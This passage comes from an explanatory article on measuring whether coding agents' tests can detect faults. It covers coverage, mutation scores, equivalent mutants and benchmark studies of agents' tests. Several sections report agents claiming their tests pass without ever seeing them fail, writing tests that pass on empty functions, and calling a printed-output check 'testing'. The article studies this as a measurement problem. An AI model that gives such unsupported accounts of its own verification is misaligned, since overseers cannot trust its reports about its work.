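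Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Some projects had almost no coverage and others had nearly full coverage. A suite that runs a tenth of a program cannot detect faults in the rest, so this difference alone produces a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection. Two equally large samples of one project's tests differ far less in coverage, so the number of faults they detect depends more on how well each test checks the code it runs.

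Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that comparing random test sets of a fixed size was the wrong experiment. Developers don't write tests at random until they reach a set number, such as 30. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, whatever the real cause.

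They simulated a more realistic procedure on 231 real bugs from Java projects. They started with no tests, added an existing test whenever it ran something new, and compared the result with equally large sets. Choosing by coverage detected more bugs than choosing at random, and did at least as well as choosing by planted faults. This held only until the tests had covered everything they could, after which the best strategy was to switch to planted faults. Coverage was also a poor guide to which tests a project could drop. When the researchers trimmed sets while keeping coverage the same, the sets lost much of their ability to detect the bug, while most of those trimmed by planted faults kept it.

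Coverage of a patch stops improving after far fewer tests than coverage of a whole program. A suite for a large project may need hundreds of tests to reach that point. In the shop example, one call each to `fee` and `banner` covers all four changed lines, whatever the order size.

### What low coverage rules out

Coverage can reliably show only that a test did not check a changed line. If a test never runs the line, then, syntax errors aside, it would have given the same result whatever that line did. One run with a coverage tool switched on shows which lines the test runs. The agent needs no reference fix, since it can look at the lines of its own patch. The method also works for new features, where a failure on the old code means little. If `express_fee` has a special case for islands and no test runs that line, the tests cannot have checked the island price.

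The filter is unreliable in some cases. A fix may change a configuration file, which a test can check without running any line in it. Some tests start the program as a separate process, which a coverage tool may not follow unless it is set up to. The more serious problem is code that the agent forgot to write. An agent that repairs `fee` and overlooks `banner` can cover 100% of its own patch, because the missing change is not in the patch.

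Coverage can also help to choose among tests that have already passed a stricter check. *DPIAgent* uses coverage to break ties in the patches' vote on its candidate tests, following a method from *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025).

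## Does the check notice a fault put in on purpose?

A test can run a changed line and still ignore what the line does. The direct way to find out is to break the line and see whether the test fails. Mutation testing does this many times over. Richard Lipton proposed the idea as a student in 1971, and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, presented it to working programmers. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, with one small alteration in each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If no test kills a mutant, it survives. The procedure has five steps:

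1. Run the tests on the original program and note which ones pass.
2. Make the mutants.
3. Discard those that do not compile or load.
4. Run the tests on each remaining mutant. It counts as killed if any test that passed in step 1 now fails.
5. Work out the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

If *M* mutants run, *E* of them are equivalent to the original and the tests kill *K*, then

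mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*)

Without step 1, a test with a misspelled import would kill every mutant and score 100%. Models write enough broken tests for this to matter. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, therefore subtract the tests that fail on the original program *P* from those that fail on the mutant *m*, and count *m* as a survivor if nothing is left:

Fail(*T*, *m*) \ Fail(*T*, *P*) = ∅

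Step 3 prevents a similar error, because every test fails on a program that cannot start. Tools differ in how they handle mutants that run past a time limit. Chang and colleagues discard them, although a good test should expose an endless loop.

### Five mutants of the shop's fee

Take the repaired fee function from the shop:

```
def fee(items):
    if items >= 10:
        return 0
    return 5
```

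The table shows five mutants and three sets of tests. Set A asserts that `fee(20)` is 0 and `fee(3)` is 5. Set B adds the assertion that `fee(10)` is 0. Set C calls the function with 20 and 3 but asserts only that each result is a number.

| Mutant | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 10` becomes `> 10` | survives | killed | survives |
| `>= 10` becomes `>= 11` | survives | killed | survives |
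| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | killed | killed | survives |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | killed | killed | survives |
| the whole body becomes `return None` | killed | killed | killed |
| **Mutation score** | 60% | 100% | 20% |

All three sets run every line and take both branches, so their coverage is identical. The first mutant is the shop's original bug, and set A misses it.

The mutants survive for different reasons. Set A never tests an order of 10, so it needs a new input. Set C receives a fee of 1 from the third mutant and accepts it, so it needs a stronger assertion. A list of survivors alone does not show which remedy applies. For future work, Chang and colleagues suggest a tool that would report whether the tests never reached the fault, reached it without effect, or produced a wrong value that no assertion checked.

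The gap between coverage and mutation score can be even wider for tests written by a model than for set C. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for one short Java function that covered every line and branch but killed 4% of the mutants. In another of the paper's examples, a mutant of a function that checks whether a date is valid changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so the function rejects the first of the month. The model often left out day 1. It tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days well inside the month, which both accept.

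A mutation score matches the check's sensitivity only if the agent's real mistakes come in the same proportions as the mutants. In the shop, the first two mutants are one fault counted twice, because `> 10` and `>= 11` mean the same thing for whole numbers. If the tool had made only one of them, set A would have scored 75% instead of 60% with no change to the tests.

### Mutants that no test can kill

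Suppose the tool also changes `items >= 10` to `items > 9`. For whole numbers of items, this mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. If it were counted as an ordinary survivor, set B's score would stay at five out of six, or 83%, however many tests the agent added. Whether a mutant is equivalent to the original depends on the inputs the program may receive. If the shop charged by weight, a test with an order of 9.5 kilograms would kill this mutant.

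A person can see the equivalence here at a glance, but no program can do so in every case. Consider this function and a mutant that returns 6 in place of 5:

```
def fee(items):
    search()
    return 5
```

If `search` finishes, the two versions return different fees. If it runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A tool that could always identify equivalent mutants could therefore always determine whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

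The same obstacle rules out a perfect test generator. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, point out that if a tool could always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant, we could decide whether a mutant is equivalent by running it and the original program on those tests and comparing the results.

Studies can only approximate which mutants are equivalent to the original code. For each mutant that the project's own tests miss, Charoosaei and colleagues show a model the original and altered functions and ask for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. If the model succeeds within a fixed number of attempts and the test is reliable, the mutant is not equivalent. If the model fails, the mutant may be equivalent or just hard to detect, and the researchers drop it. This keeps false faults out of the data but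 also removes some of the most difficult real ones, so a score on the remaining mutants will tend to be too high.

Leaving equivalent mutants in the count has the opposite effect. Chang and colleagues divide by all the mutants that compile, and report that 3.45% of theirs were equivalent. Since 36.2% of the valid mutants survived, roughly a tenth of the survivors were equivalent, if both percentages have the same base. A survivor in that experiment was therefore much more likely to indicate a gap in the tests than to be a harmless change.

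### Where the faults come from

The crudest fault replaces a function's body with a stub, as the last mutant in the shop does. Making one requires no knowledge of the code, and each function yields one mutant. A test that passes on the stub has not checked the function's result, so this is a good screen for empty tests. But set C kills the stub by asserting only that the fee is a number, so killing a stub is very weak evidence that a test would notice a subtle mistake.

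Most tools work with a fixed list of mutation operators, which are rules for altering code, such as swapping one comparison for another, deleting a statement or changing a constant. The tools apply them wherever the syntax allows, regardless of the code's purpose. Goel and colleagues used mutmut, a Python tool, to list every possible mutant in the code that agents had changed in 6,728 patches. Of the 96,790 mutants it found, 43.3% altered an argument in a function call and 19.9% altered a piece of text. In the smaller set of mutants that they ran, the benchmark's task tests killed 88.5% of those with an altered condition but only 66.3% of those with an altered constant. Because the mix of operators affects the score, two mutation scores are hard to compare unless the same operators produced the mutants.

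Operators can also encode mistakes that programmers are known to make. Budd and colleagues noticed that many errors in FORTRAN programs came from confusing the language with ALGOL. A FORTRAN loop always ran at least once, even when its limits implied that it should not run, whereas an ALGOL loop could be skipped. They added an operator that gave one kind of loop the behavior of the other, so the tester had to supply data that revealed the difference.

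When judging an agent's patch, it makes sense to plant faults only near the change, because in a large project mutants elsewhere would mostly measure the old tests, as total coverage does. Goel and colleagues mutated only the lines an agent had changed. Charoosaei and colleagues mutated the functions that a pull request touched and the other methods of the same class. They then discarded every mutant that the project's existing tests killed, so any mutant a new test killed was a fault the existing tests would have missed. Like coverage of the changed lines, though, mutants of the patch cannot reveal code that the agent forgot to write.

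Language models can also write mutants, and can use the meaning of the code to do it. Meta's system ACH prompts a model to write faults related to one concern, then to write tests that kill those mutants. Wang, Xu and colleagues say the work covered apps where privacy is critical, such as WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta judged the results partly by whether its engineers accepted the tests. In the shop, a model prompted for privacy faults might write a mutant that copies the customer's address into a public log, which no standard operator would produce. The score covers only the chosen concern, so a suite that catches every privacy mutant may still miss an error in the fee.

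### Setting a mutant writer against a test writer

Chang and colleagues' system, AdverTest, uses mutants to improve tests as well as to grade them. One agent writes tests for a Java function while another writes mutants, each of which must change exactly one line. For each mutant that survives the tests, the system tells the test writer what changed, for example that `return x+y` became `return x-y`, and asks for a test that tells the two versions apart. The mutant writer then adds faults on lines that the tests do not run and new variations on lines where earlier mutants survived. The agents take turns, and the test writer always goes last.

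On 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, AdverTest's tests found 66.6%. The best earlier method based on a language model, HITS, found 61.4%, and the older search-based tool EvoSuite found 44.4%, although EvoSuite's tests covered more of the code. A smaller experiment on 50 of the bugs, with a weaker model, varied the feedback:

| What the test writer received | Bugs found | Lines covered |
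|---|---|---|
| Surviving mutants written by the model | 54% | 88.2% |
| Surviving mutants from Major, a rule-based tool | 46% | 85.7% |
| Only the news that some mutants had survived | 40% | 77.5% |
| Only the lines that no test had run | 34% | 80.3% |
| No feedback | 26% | 68.6% |

Descriptions of surviving mutants helped far more than a list of uncovered lines. Who wrote the mutants mattered less, since the difference between 54% and 46% is four bugs out of 50.

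One of the bugs shows how a mutant can guide the search. A method in the charting library JFreeChart places blocks inside a container of fixed size. It crashed when the left-hand block was wider than the container, because the space left for the next block came out negative. The fix wraps the subtraction in `Math.max`. Neither the first tests nor those of the four rival tools tried such a block. The mutant writer produced 70 mutants, two of which changed `Math.max`. Both survived, and after seeing them the test writer made a container narrower than its left-hand block.

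AdverTest had the advantage of working on the *fixed* program, and the researchers used the buggy one only to score the finished tests. In this example, the mutant writer could recreate the old bug by damaging the fix. An agent that had never thought of oversized blocks would have no `Math.max` in its patch, and nothing would prompt it to test for them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they say that in most cases no mutant falls on code that the fix introduced. All the rival tools also worked from the fixed version, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 66.6% is a poor guide to how many bugs the method would find in an agent's own faulty patch.

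Where the mutants are placed also matters. A Python version of AdverTest found seven of 12 recent bugs. Its mutants had clustered on a few lines, and other lines that the tests ran had none. Once the system also planted faults on those lines, it found 11 of the bugs.

### Why small faults might stand for real ones

Real bugs are rarely as simple as a changed constant, so a high score needs some further argument before it says anything about them. Budd and colleagues offered one based on elimination. Let *P* be the program and Φ the set of all programs close to it. The competent-programmer hypothesis holds that a competent author gets the program right or nearly right, so that either *P* or some program in Φ is correct. Now suppose we have a set of tests with two properties:

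- *P* gives the right answer on every test.
- Every program in Φ that is not equivalent to *P* gives a different answer from *P* on at least one test.

Then *P* must be correct. If it were not, some other program *Q* in Φ would be correct, and *Q* would differ from *P* on some test. *P* would be wrong on that test, which contradicts the first property.

Φ is far too large to try in full, so in practice testers use only the mutants with a single small change. The coupling effect is the conjecture that this is enough, because tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch the complicated ones.

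Budd and colleagues proved a version of it for decision tables, a very restricted kind of program. Each rule in a table lists the actions to take when certain conditions hold. For each condition, the rule requires yes, requires no or accepts either. A mutant changes one "either" to a yes or a no. With *n* conditions and *m* rules, there are at most 2*nm* mutants, and killing each takes at most one test. For 20 conditions and 10 rules, that means at most 400 tests, compared with 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs. The program is correct if it passes those tests and they kill every non-equivalent mutant. The proof needs several assumptions, including that no two rules lead to the same actions. The paper shows that the result can fail without this assumption by giving two tables that agree on eight inputs but disagree on another, even though those eight inputs kill all the mutants of one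 table.

For ordinary programming languages there is no such proof, but one of their FORTRAN cases shows how coupling can work. Earlier researchers had inserted an error into a statistics routine, which made it read the wrong entry in a list and use the upper limit of the data as the number of intervals. A mutant elsewhere in the routine replaced a variable in a comparison with the number 1. Killing it requires data with an upper limit below 1. On such data the faulty line sets the number of intervals to zero or less, and the routine reaches outside its table. So an input chosen to kill a trivial mutant also exposes an unrelated error.

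They also tried to defeat the method. An expert who knew the 25 errors in 11 faulty programs looked for test data that killed every mutant but never triggered the error. He succeeded for five errors and failed for the other 20. Requiring the tests to take every branch would have guaranteed finding only eight. Three of the five errors he hid were omissions, such as a missing clause in a condition, which is not surprising because mutants can only alter code that exists. Still, he could not hide the other seven omissions.

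The competent-programmer hypothesis assumes that the author understood the task, which is not always true of agents. An agent that gets a boundary condition wrong has still written a program close to the correct one, so mutants resemble its mistake. But an agent that misreads the issue, like the one that charged a reduced fee of 3, may write clean code that does the wrong thing, and its tests can kill every mutant of that code without exposing the misreading.

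### Do mutants predict the detection of real bugs?

The coverage studies by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Gopinath and colleagues counted planted faults, so their conclusions also depend on whether such faults behave like real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But only one of the eight programs in that study came with real faults.

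A later and much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), used 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java projects and 230,000 generated mutants. For each bug, the study compared two sets of tests that were identical except that one included a test that exposes the bug. If that test also kills mutants that the other tests missed, the bug is coupled to those mutants, meaning that a tester trying to kill them could have found the bug.

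They found such coupling for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would need new or stronger mutation operators. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants, which they treat as an inherent limit of the method. They also accounted for the possibility that a better test kills more mutants only because it runs more code. In 258 of the 480 pairs of test sets, the added test did not increase coverage. Across all the tests, the number of mutants killed predicted the detection of real bugs better than the share of statements run.

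*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) used a stricter standard and got a less favorable result. It compared 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real faults and graded how strongly they were coupled, not just whether they were. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Most kills are therefore weak evidence about any particular bug, and these kills make up most of a score that weights all mutants equally.

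Inozemtseva and Holmes had objected to coverage as a measure because larger sets of tests have higher coverage and find more bugs anyway. Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, raised the same objection to mutation scores. Using real faults in large C and Java programs, they found only a weak correlation between mutation score and bug detection among test sets of the same size. Yet the sets with the highest scores found significantly more bugs than random sets of that size.

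Chen and colleagues argued that holding test-set size fixed is the wrong comparison, but the practical advice hardly changes if they are right. Writing tests to kill surviving mutants is a good way to find more bugs, but a difference between mutation scores of 70% and 75% is weak evidence about which of two test sets would catch the next bug. For an agent with an unfinished patch, the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score.

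### Checks without assertions

When an agent checks its work by running a script and reading the output, nothing can fail in the usual sense, so steps 1 and 4 of the procedure need a different definition of a kill.

Another way to test a script is to compare its printed output with and without the fault. Goel and colleagues also ran their model-written scripts, which call the changed code and print the results, on mutants, and counted a mutant as killed if it changed any returned value or error. The scripts killed 239 mutants. They were available only for tasks with at most 485 of the planned mutants, so they killed about half of those or more. But a changed output only gives the agent a chance to notice the fault. Suppose the shop's agent prints the fees for 20, 10 and 3 items. The repaired code prints 0, 0, 5, and the mutant with `> 10` prints 0, 5, 5. The agent will notice the fault if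 it checks these numbers against the shop's rule, but not if it only checks that the script runs without crashing.

The check consists of the script and the agent's reading of its output, so the measurement has to include both. We can run the script on the mutant, give the agent the output along with the original task, and ask whether the work is correct. The mutant counts as killed if the agent accepts the original code but rejects the mutant. The agent judging the mutant must not have seen the original's output, or it could reject the mutant just because the numbers had changed. Running the original through the same procedure also gives the false alarm rate.

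Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, used a similar definition for systems in which several agents hand requests to one another. They altered these systems by, for instance, removing a handoff or lifting a ban on using some tool. Under one of their criteria, a test kills a mutant if the system's final verdict changes from completing the request to refusing it, or if the system takes different steps. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, they ran every test three times on the original and three times on the mutant and used the majority result.

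A majority vote makes each kill more dependable, but it can misstate the sensitivity of a check that an agent will run only once before reporting that it is done. If an agent notices a fault with probability *p* on each reading, it notices the fault in at least two readings out of three with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), so a 30% chance becomes 22% and a 70% chance becomes 78%. For a check that runs once, the share of readings that reject the mutant is the better estimate.

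## How do the tests that coding agents write score?

Goel and colleagues ran mutation testing on the tests that agents had left in their patches. They started from 6,728 patches that had solved their tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from seven Claude models, seven GPT models, three Gemini Flash models and Kimi K3, all working in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The weakest model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the strongest was Claude Opus 5.5.

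The tasks require only a fix, but 81.5% of the patches also change a test file. The rate varies widely by model. GPT-6 Astra changed tests in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367.

For the mutation runs, the researchers took 387 tasks where an agent had changed both the program and its tests. They dropped 116, mostly because of differences in the test environment, which left 271. They then mutated the lines the agents had changed, which gave 1,962 usable mutants, about seven per task. As usual, a mutant counted as killed only if a test that had passed in a control run on the unaltered patch failed or crashed on the mutant.

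| Tests | Mutants killed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | 41.1–50.1% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% | 63.7–72.5% |
| The same files as the agent left them, old and new tests together | 79.7% | 76.2–83.1% |
| The benchmark's task tests | 77.1% | 73.6–80.5% |

The agents' tests score well above the old ones, but that comparison is a little unfair because the old tests were written before the fix, without its behavior in mind. More impressively, the agents' work raised the kill rate of those files from 45.6% to 79.7%, about level with the task tests, which include both the developers' tests for the fix and older tests from the project.

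Some of the 68.1% comes from old tests that an agent only edited. If we exclude kills that the unedited version of the same test also made, the figure falls to 58.8%. But the agents' tests also killed 22.7% of the mutants that the task tests missed (102 mutants across 46 tasks), so maintainers of such benchmarks could use agents' tests to fill gaps in their own.

Agents test some of their code much less thoroughly than the rest. Their tests killed 73.2% of the mutants in blocks that the program needs to pass the task tests, but only 31.2% in blocks that can be removed without any task test failing. The task tests also killed 31.2% of the mutants in these removable blocks, which is unsurprising because they pass even when the whole block is missing. The agents' tests did no better, even though the agents wrote the blocks themselves. The blocks are seldom redundant, since removing the block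 changed what the program did in 89% of those that the researchers probed with small scripts.

### Few agents see their tests fail

An agent may never have seen its test fail, even if the test kills mutants. For 5,439 of the patches that edit tests, the records show the step at which the agent wrote each part. In 52.0% of these, the agent wrote all its surviving tests after the last code edit that the fix needed. In another 31.3%, it wrote tests and code in the same step, with no tests before that. Only 16.7% contain a test written before the fix was complete.

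Only 8.7% of these patches have a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it. Most of those patches come from OpenAI's newer models. The rate was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 29.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 11.8% for GPT-6 Sol. It was below 10% for every other model, and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, which solved the most tasks.

Goel and colleagues report kill rates only for all the models together, so we can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's habit leads to better tests. Many of the other agents' tests evidently could detect faults, but the agents had no evidence of this when they reported that the tests passed.

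### Deleting what the tests do not miss

The same agents' tests look worse in the deletion experiment, which removed blocks of code from each patch if the agent's own tests still passed without them. Of the 2,495 patches, 86.6% still solved their task afterward. This figure is inflated by 1,468 patches that had only one block, which the experiment could not break because it never deletes a patch's last block.

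The patches that broke were therefore all among the other 1,027, and about a third of those stopped solving their task. Even when a block could be removed only if the project's older tests also passed, about a quarter stopped solving it. Without the rule that protects the last block, 84.3% of all patches would still have worked, instead of 86.6%. So in roughly 2% of patches, the agent's tests would apparently still have passed with the entire fix removed.

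These tests were probably better than average. The experiment excluded most of the roughly 6,700 patches, usually because the agent had left no separate test command the researchers could rerun.

Tests that kill two thirds of mutants can still miss many deleted blocks, because mutants are often easier to detect. A mutant often breaks something that used to work, for instance by changing an argument in a call that every input goes through, and almost any test of that code will fail. Deleting a block restores the old behavior, which was fine for most inputs, so only a test of what the block adds will fail. Goel and colleagues found that most of the wrongly deleted blocks implement behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the existing ones exercise. In the shop, an agent's tests may kill every mutant of `fee` and still pass if someone removes the repair to `banner`. So when a patch has several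 parts, passing tests are decent evidence that the main case works but much weaker evidence that the rest does.

### Tests that pass on an empty function

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, gives agents 90 test-writing tasks in real code bases. Each task describes some behavior in plain language, and the agent has to find the relevant code, work out the edge cases and write the tests.

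The tests then run twice. They must pass on the working code, then fail or crash when a stub that does nothing useful replaces the body of the function under test. To solve the task, an agent must also submit an accurate list of its tests and satisfy the required items on a checklist of cases the tests should cover. Another model grades the checklist.

One task concerns paperless-ngx, a program for archiving documents. The function under test, `handle_mail_rule`, processes incoming mail, and its stub only returns 0. GPT-5.4 tested how the function handles messages the program has already seen. Its test asserted that the function returned 0, that a counter of calls was 0 and that the mailbox held two messages. All three assertions hold when the function does nothing, so the test passed on the stub.

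The test could catch a version that wrongly processed old mail again, but a set of tests also needs cases where something is supposed to happen. The reference solution has the function mark two messages as read, which takes the counter from 0 to 2, or delete messages, which shrinks the mailbox from three to one. An empty function fails both cases. Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same pattern in other failures by the top models, whose tests covered the code thoroughly but had assertions too weak to distinguish it from a broken version.

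GPT-5.4 in Codex scored highest overall, solving 44.4% of the test-writing tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 38.5% in Claude Code and 43.3% in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and MiniMax M2.5 came last with 18.6%. These figures are lower than the share of tests that caught the stub, because every model compared in mini-SWE-agent passed the stub check more often than the checklist. The figures date from May 2026, and the newest models probably do better, since each release from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 beat the one before on a sample of 30 tasks.

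Some of the benchmark's stubs are easy to catch because they raise a "not implemented" error, which crashes any test that calls them, even one with no assertions. A stub that returns a plausible value, like the 0 in the mail example, better shows whether the assertions can detect a fault.

### More printed values than assertions

Many of the test files that agents write while working contain few assertions. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests that models wrote while fixing issues from SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. The prompt recommended testing edge cases, but the models could decide whether and how to do so.

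They ran a program over the files to count assertions and print statements. A print counted only if it displayed something computed while the program ran, so fixed messages such as "Test passed" did not add to the total. These are the counts over 500 tasks per model:

| Model | Assertions | Printed values | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,159 | 8,462 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 466 | 1,382 | 3.0 |
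| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,527 | 9,758 | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 3,115 | 16,885 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 1,529 | 7,709 | 5.0 |

A sixth model, GPT-5.2, created test files in only 12 of its 500 tasks, too few to compare.

A printed value works as a check only if the agent compares it with the right answer. Most of the prints displayed results, intermediate values or object fields, which an agent could compare with the right answer. Between 19% and 25% reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded.

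The agents used few assertions, but in every model's files more than half of them required an exact value. About 15–20% were basic checks, such as whether a result exists or has the right type, and these would still pass with most wrong fees.

Chen and colleagues counted statements without planting faults, so their results do not give a kill rate. They also included temporary files that the agent may have deleted before it finished. The tests that remain in a patch look more like ordinary tests. Goel and colleagues found that 72.0% of the blocks that agents had changed in test files belonged to a test with an assertion. The models also differ, since Chen and colleagues studied models from 2025. Still, an agent that says it "tested" a fix may mean only that it ran a script and looked at the output.

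### Agents compared with people

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed all the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had agents write new ones. They planted up to 120 small faults in each project and compared the agents' tests with the originals. To make it harder for the models to reproduce memorized tests, they also renamed things in the code and cut off internet access.

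All three agents did better than the projects' own developers on average, but less so on larger projects:

| Author of the tests | Mutation score, all projects | Under 1,000 lines | 5,000–10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8% | 86.3% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.6 in Cursor | 77.6% | 85.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 72.4% | 83.7% | 54.6% |
| The projects' developers | 62.5% | 67.4% | 56.6% |

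GPT-5.6 Sol no longer led on the largest projects. Even those projects are small by commercial standards, and Pasternak and colleagues note that companies often have more mature tests than the ones used for comparison in the study. All the agents did worse in C++ than in Python. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 89.1% in Python and 74.6% in C++.

The paper attributes much of the agents' advantage to the number of tests they wrote. That fits Claude Opus 5, which typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the developers, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which on average wrote fewer tests than the developers in each of the three languages and still beat them overall. Comparing mutants killed per test doesn't resolve this, because people differ in how much they check in each test. The developers' C++ tests killed 21 mutants each on average and their Python tests 1.4, which suggests that many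 C++ projects put a lot of checking into a few large tests. In Python, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests averaged 1.1 kills each and Claude Opus 5's averaged 0.2.

Agents wrote tests that an empty function could pass, like GPT-5.4's mail test, about as often as people did. When the researchers replaced all the functions with stubs, 13.5% of Claude Opus 5's tests still passed, as did 12.3% of Grok 4.6's and 8.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 10.7% of the developers' tests.

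GPT-5.6 Sol's records suggest why it did poorly on some projects. In 15.3% of 675 runs, it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behavior that it could have tested. In more than half of the runs, it never tried to measure coverage. The researchers then told it to list all the source files first, to work out expected results without relying on the code's output, and to look for untested lines at the end. Its mutation score on 41 projects rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, though they tried the new prompt only once on each project.

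### Writing a test without seeing the code

The agents in that study could read the code they were testing. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents requirements to write tests from, but not the code that implements them. Its benchmark, ReQ2Test-Bench, has 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with the test that the developers wrote for it. The requirements follow a fixed pattern. One for the shop might be "given an order of 10 items, when the customer checks out, then delivery is free." Besides the requirement, the agent sees the names and parameters of the functions it concerns, and parts of the project.

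The researchers tried eight setups, which combined four agents (Codex, Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider) with four models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). The best setup, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced a test that passed on the real code for 82.8% of the requirements. For only 33.8% did it produce a test that also killed every mutant the developers' test killed. On this second measure, Codex scored 31.3% with the larger GPT-6 Sol and 28.3% with the small GPT-6 Luna.

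Qi and colleagues traced 90–99% of the tests that passed but missed a mutant to requirements that were vague about the setup or did not state the expected result. If the shop's requirement says only that the customer "sees the delivery fee", the developers know from experience what the fee should be, but an agent that can't read the code has to guess the amount or leave it out of the test. A person without the developers' background knowledge would have the same problem. Luck also plays a part, since the best of three attempts met the standard 8.6–10.2 percentage points more often than a single attempt.

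### Faults in how components use each other

A function can return the right result and still do something wrong along the way. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that retries if the bank does not respond in time. The test replaces the bank with a mock, a stand-in that times out on the first call and accepts the payment on the second. A correct function then stops, but a faulty one calls the bank a third time. Both return success, so a test that checks only the result passes on both. An assertion that the function called the bank exactly twice catches the fault.

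Their benchmark has 165 Java and Python tasks. In each, the model gets a test that is missing its mocks, the mocks' responses and the assertions about calls, and has to fill them in. To see what the completed tests catch, the researchers planted faults such as a repeated call, a missing call, a wrong argument or two calls in the wrong order. They kept only faults that the reference tests caught with their assertions about calls but not with their assertions about results.

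DeepSeek-v4-pro was run by itself and in three agents, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. In Java, the model alone produced passing tests 44% of the time. The agents raised this to between 71% and 89% because they could run a test and repair it, but they were not consistently better at detecting the planted faults. Revising a test until it passes gives an agent feedback on whether the test runs, but not on whether it can detect a fault.

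### Why the results differ

Depending on the study, agents' tests can look better than people's or inadequate two times out of three. Most of this comes from differences in what the researchers measured:

| Study | How the tests came about | Planted faults | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Mostly volunteered along with a correct fix | Small changes in the fix | Mutants killed |
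| Raghavendra and colleagues | Requested for one behavior | An emptied function | Tasks that meet every requirement |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Requested for a whole project | Small changes anywhere in the program | Mutants killed, averaged over projects |
| Qi and colleagues | Requested, with the code hidden | Mutants that the developers' test kills | Tests that kill all of them |
| Ning and colleagues | Missing parts of a test requested | Wrong calls to other components | Share of the reference tests' kills |

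All-or-nothing scoring lowers scores considerably. A test with an independent 80% chance of killing each of five mutants would kill all five only 33% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a test that catches one fault in a function is more likely to catch another. Still, the tests behind the 33.8% in ReQ2Test-Bench could have killed a fairly high share of the mutants. That benchmark also gives no credit for mutants that the agent's test kills and the developers' test misses, so an agent can match the developers but not beat them.

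The instructions matter too. Pasternak and colleagues told the agents to make "every assertion one that would fail if the behavior it describes changed". That is close to a definition of a sensitive test, and an agent fixing a bug usually gets no such request. Their result is therefore better evidence of what agents can do when testing is the whole task than of what they do unprompted. The tests that Goel and colleagues graded are closer to everyday use, but a model that rarely writes tests unprompted contributes only the few it chose to write.

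Reading the code also makes high scores easier to get. An agent can copy a function's output into an assertion, which will kill nearly any mutant that changes that output, even if the original output was wrong.

The restriction to solved tasks matters most for deciding whether to trust an agent's tests. Goel and colleagues planted faults in correct patches, written by agents that had evidently understood the issue. Such an agent's tests usually expect the right behavior and have a good chance of catching a random change to the code. In *FeatureArc*, where the faults were the agents' own, the agents' last test runs rejected only about 15% of the faulty stages, though the agents may already have repaired other faults after earlier failures. The 68.1% is probably too high as an estimate of how often agents' tests catch the agents' own mistakes, since an agent's tests can also share its misreading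 of the task.

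## When can a check that notices faults still mislead?

Mutation testing treats the current code as correct, so a high score shows that the tests detect changes to that code, whether or not it is right. Suppose the shop's code still waives the fee only above 10 items, and an agent writes two tests by running it and copying the results: `fee(11)` is 0 and `fee(10)` is 5. The tests kill all five of these mutants: one that raises the limit to 11, two that each change a returned fee, one that empties the function, and one that turns `> 10` into `>= 10`. The mutation score is 100%, even though the last mutant is the correct program.

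### Tests that lock in a fault

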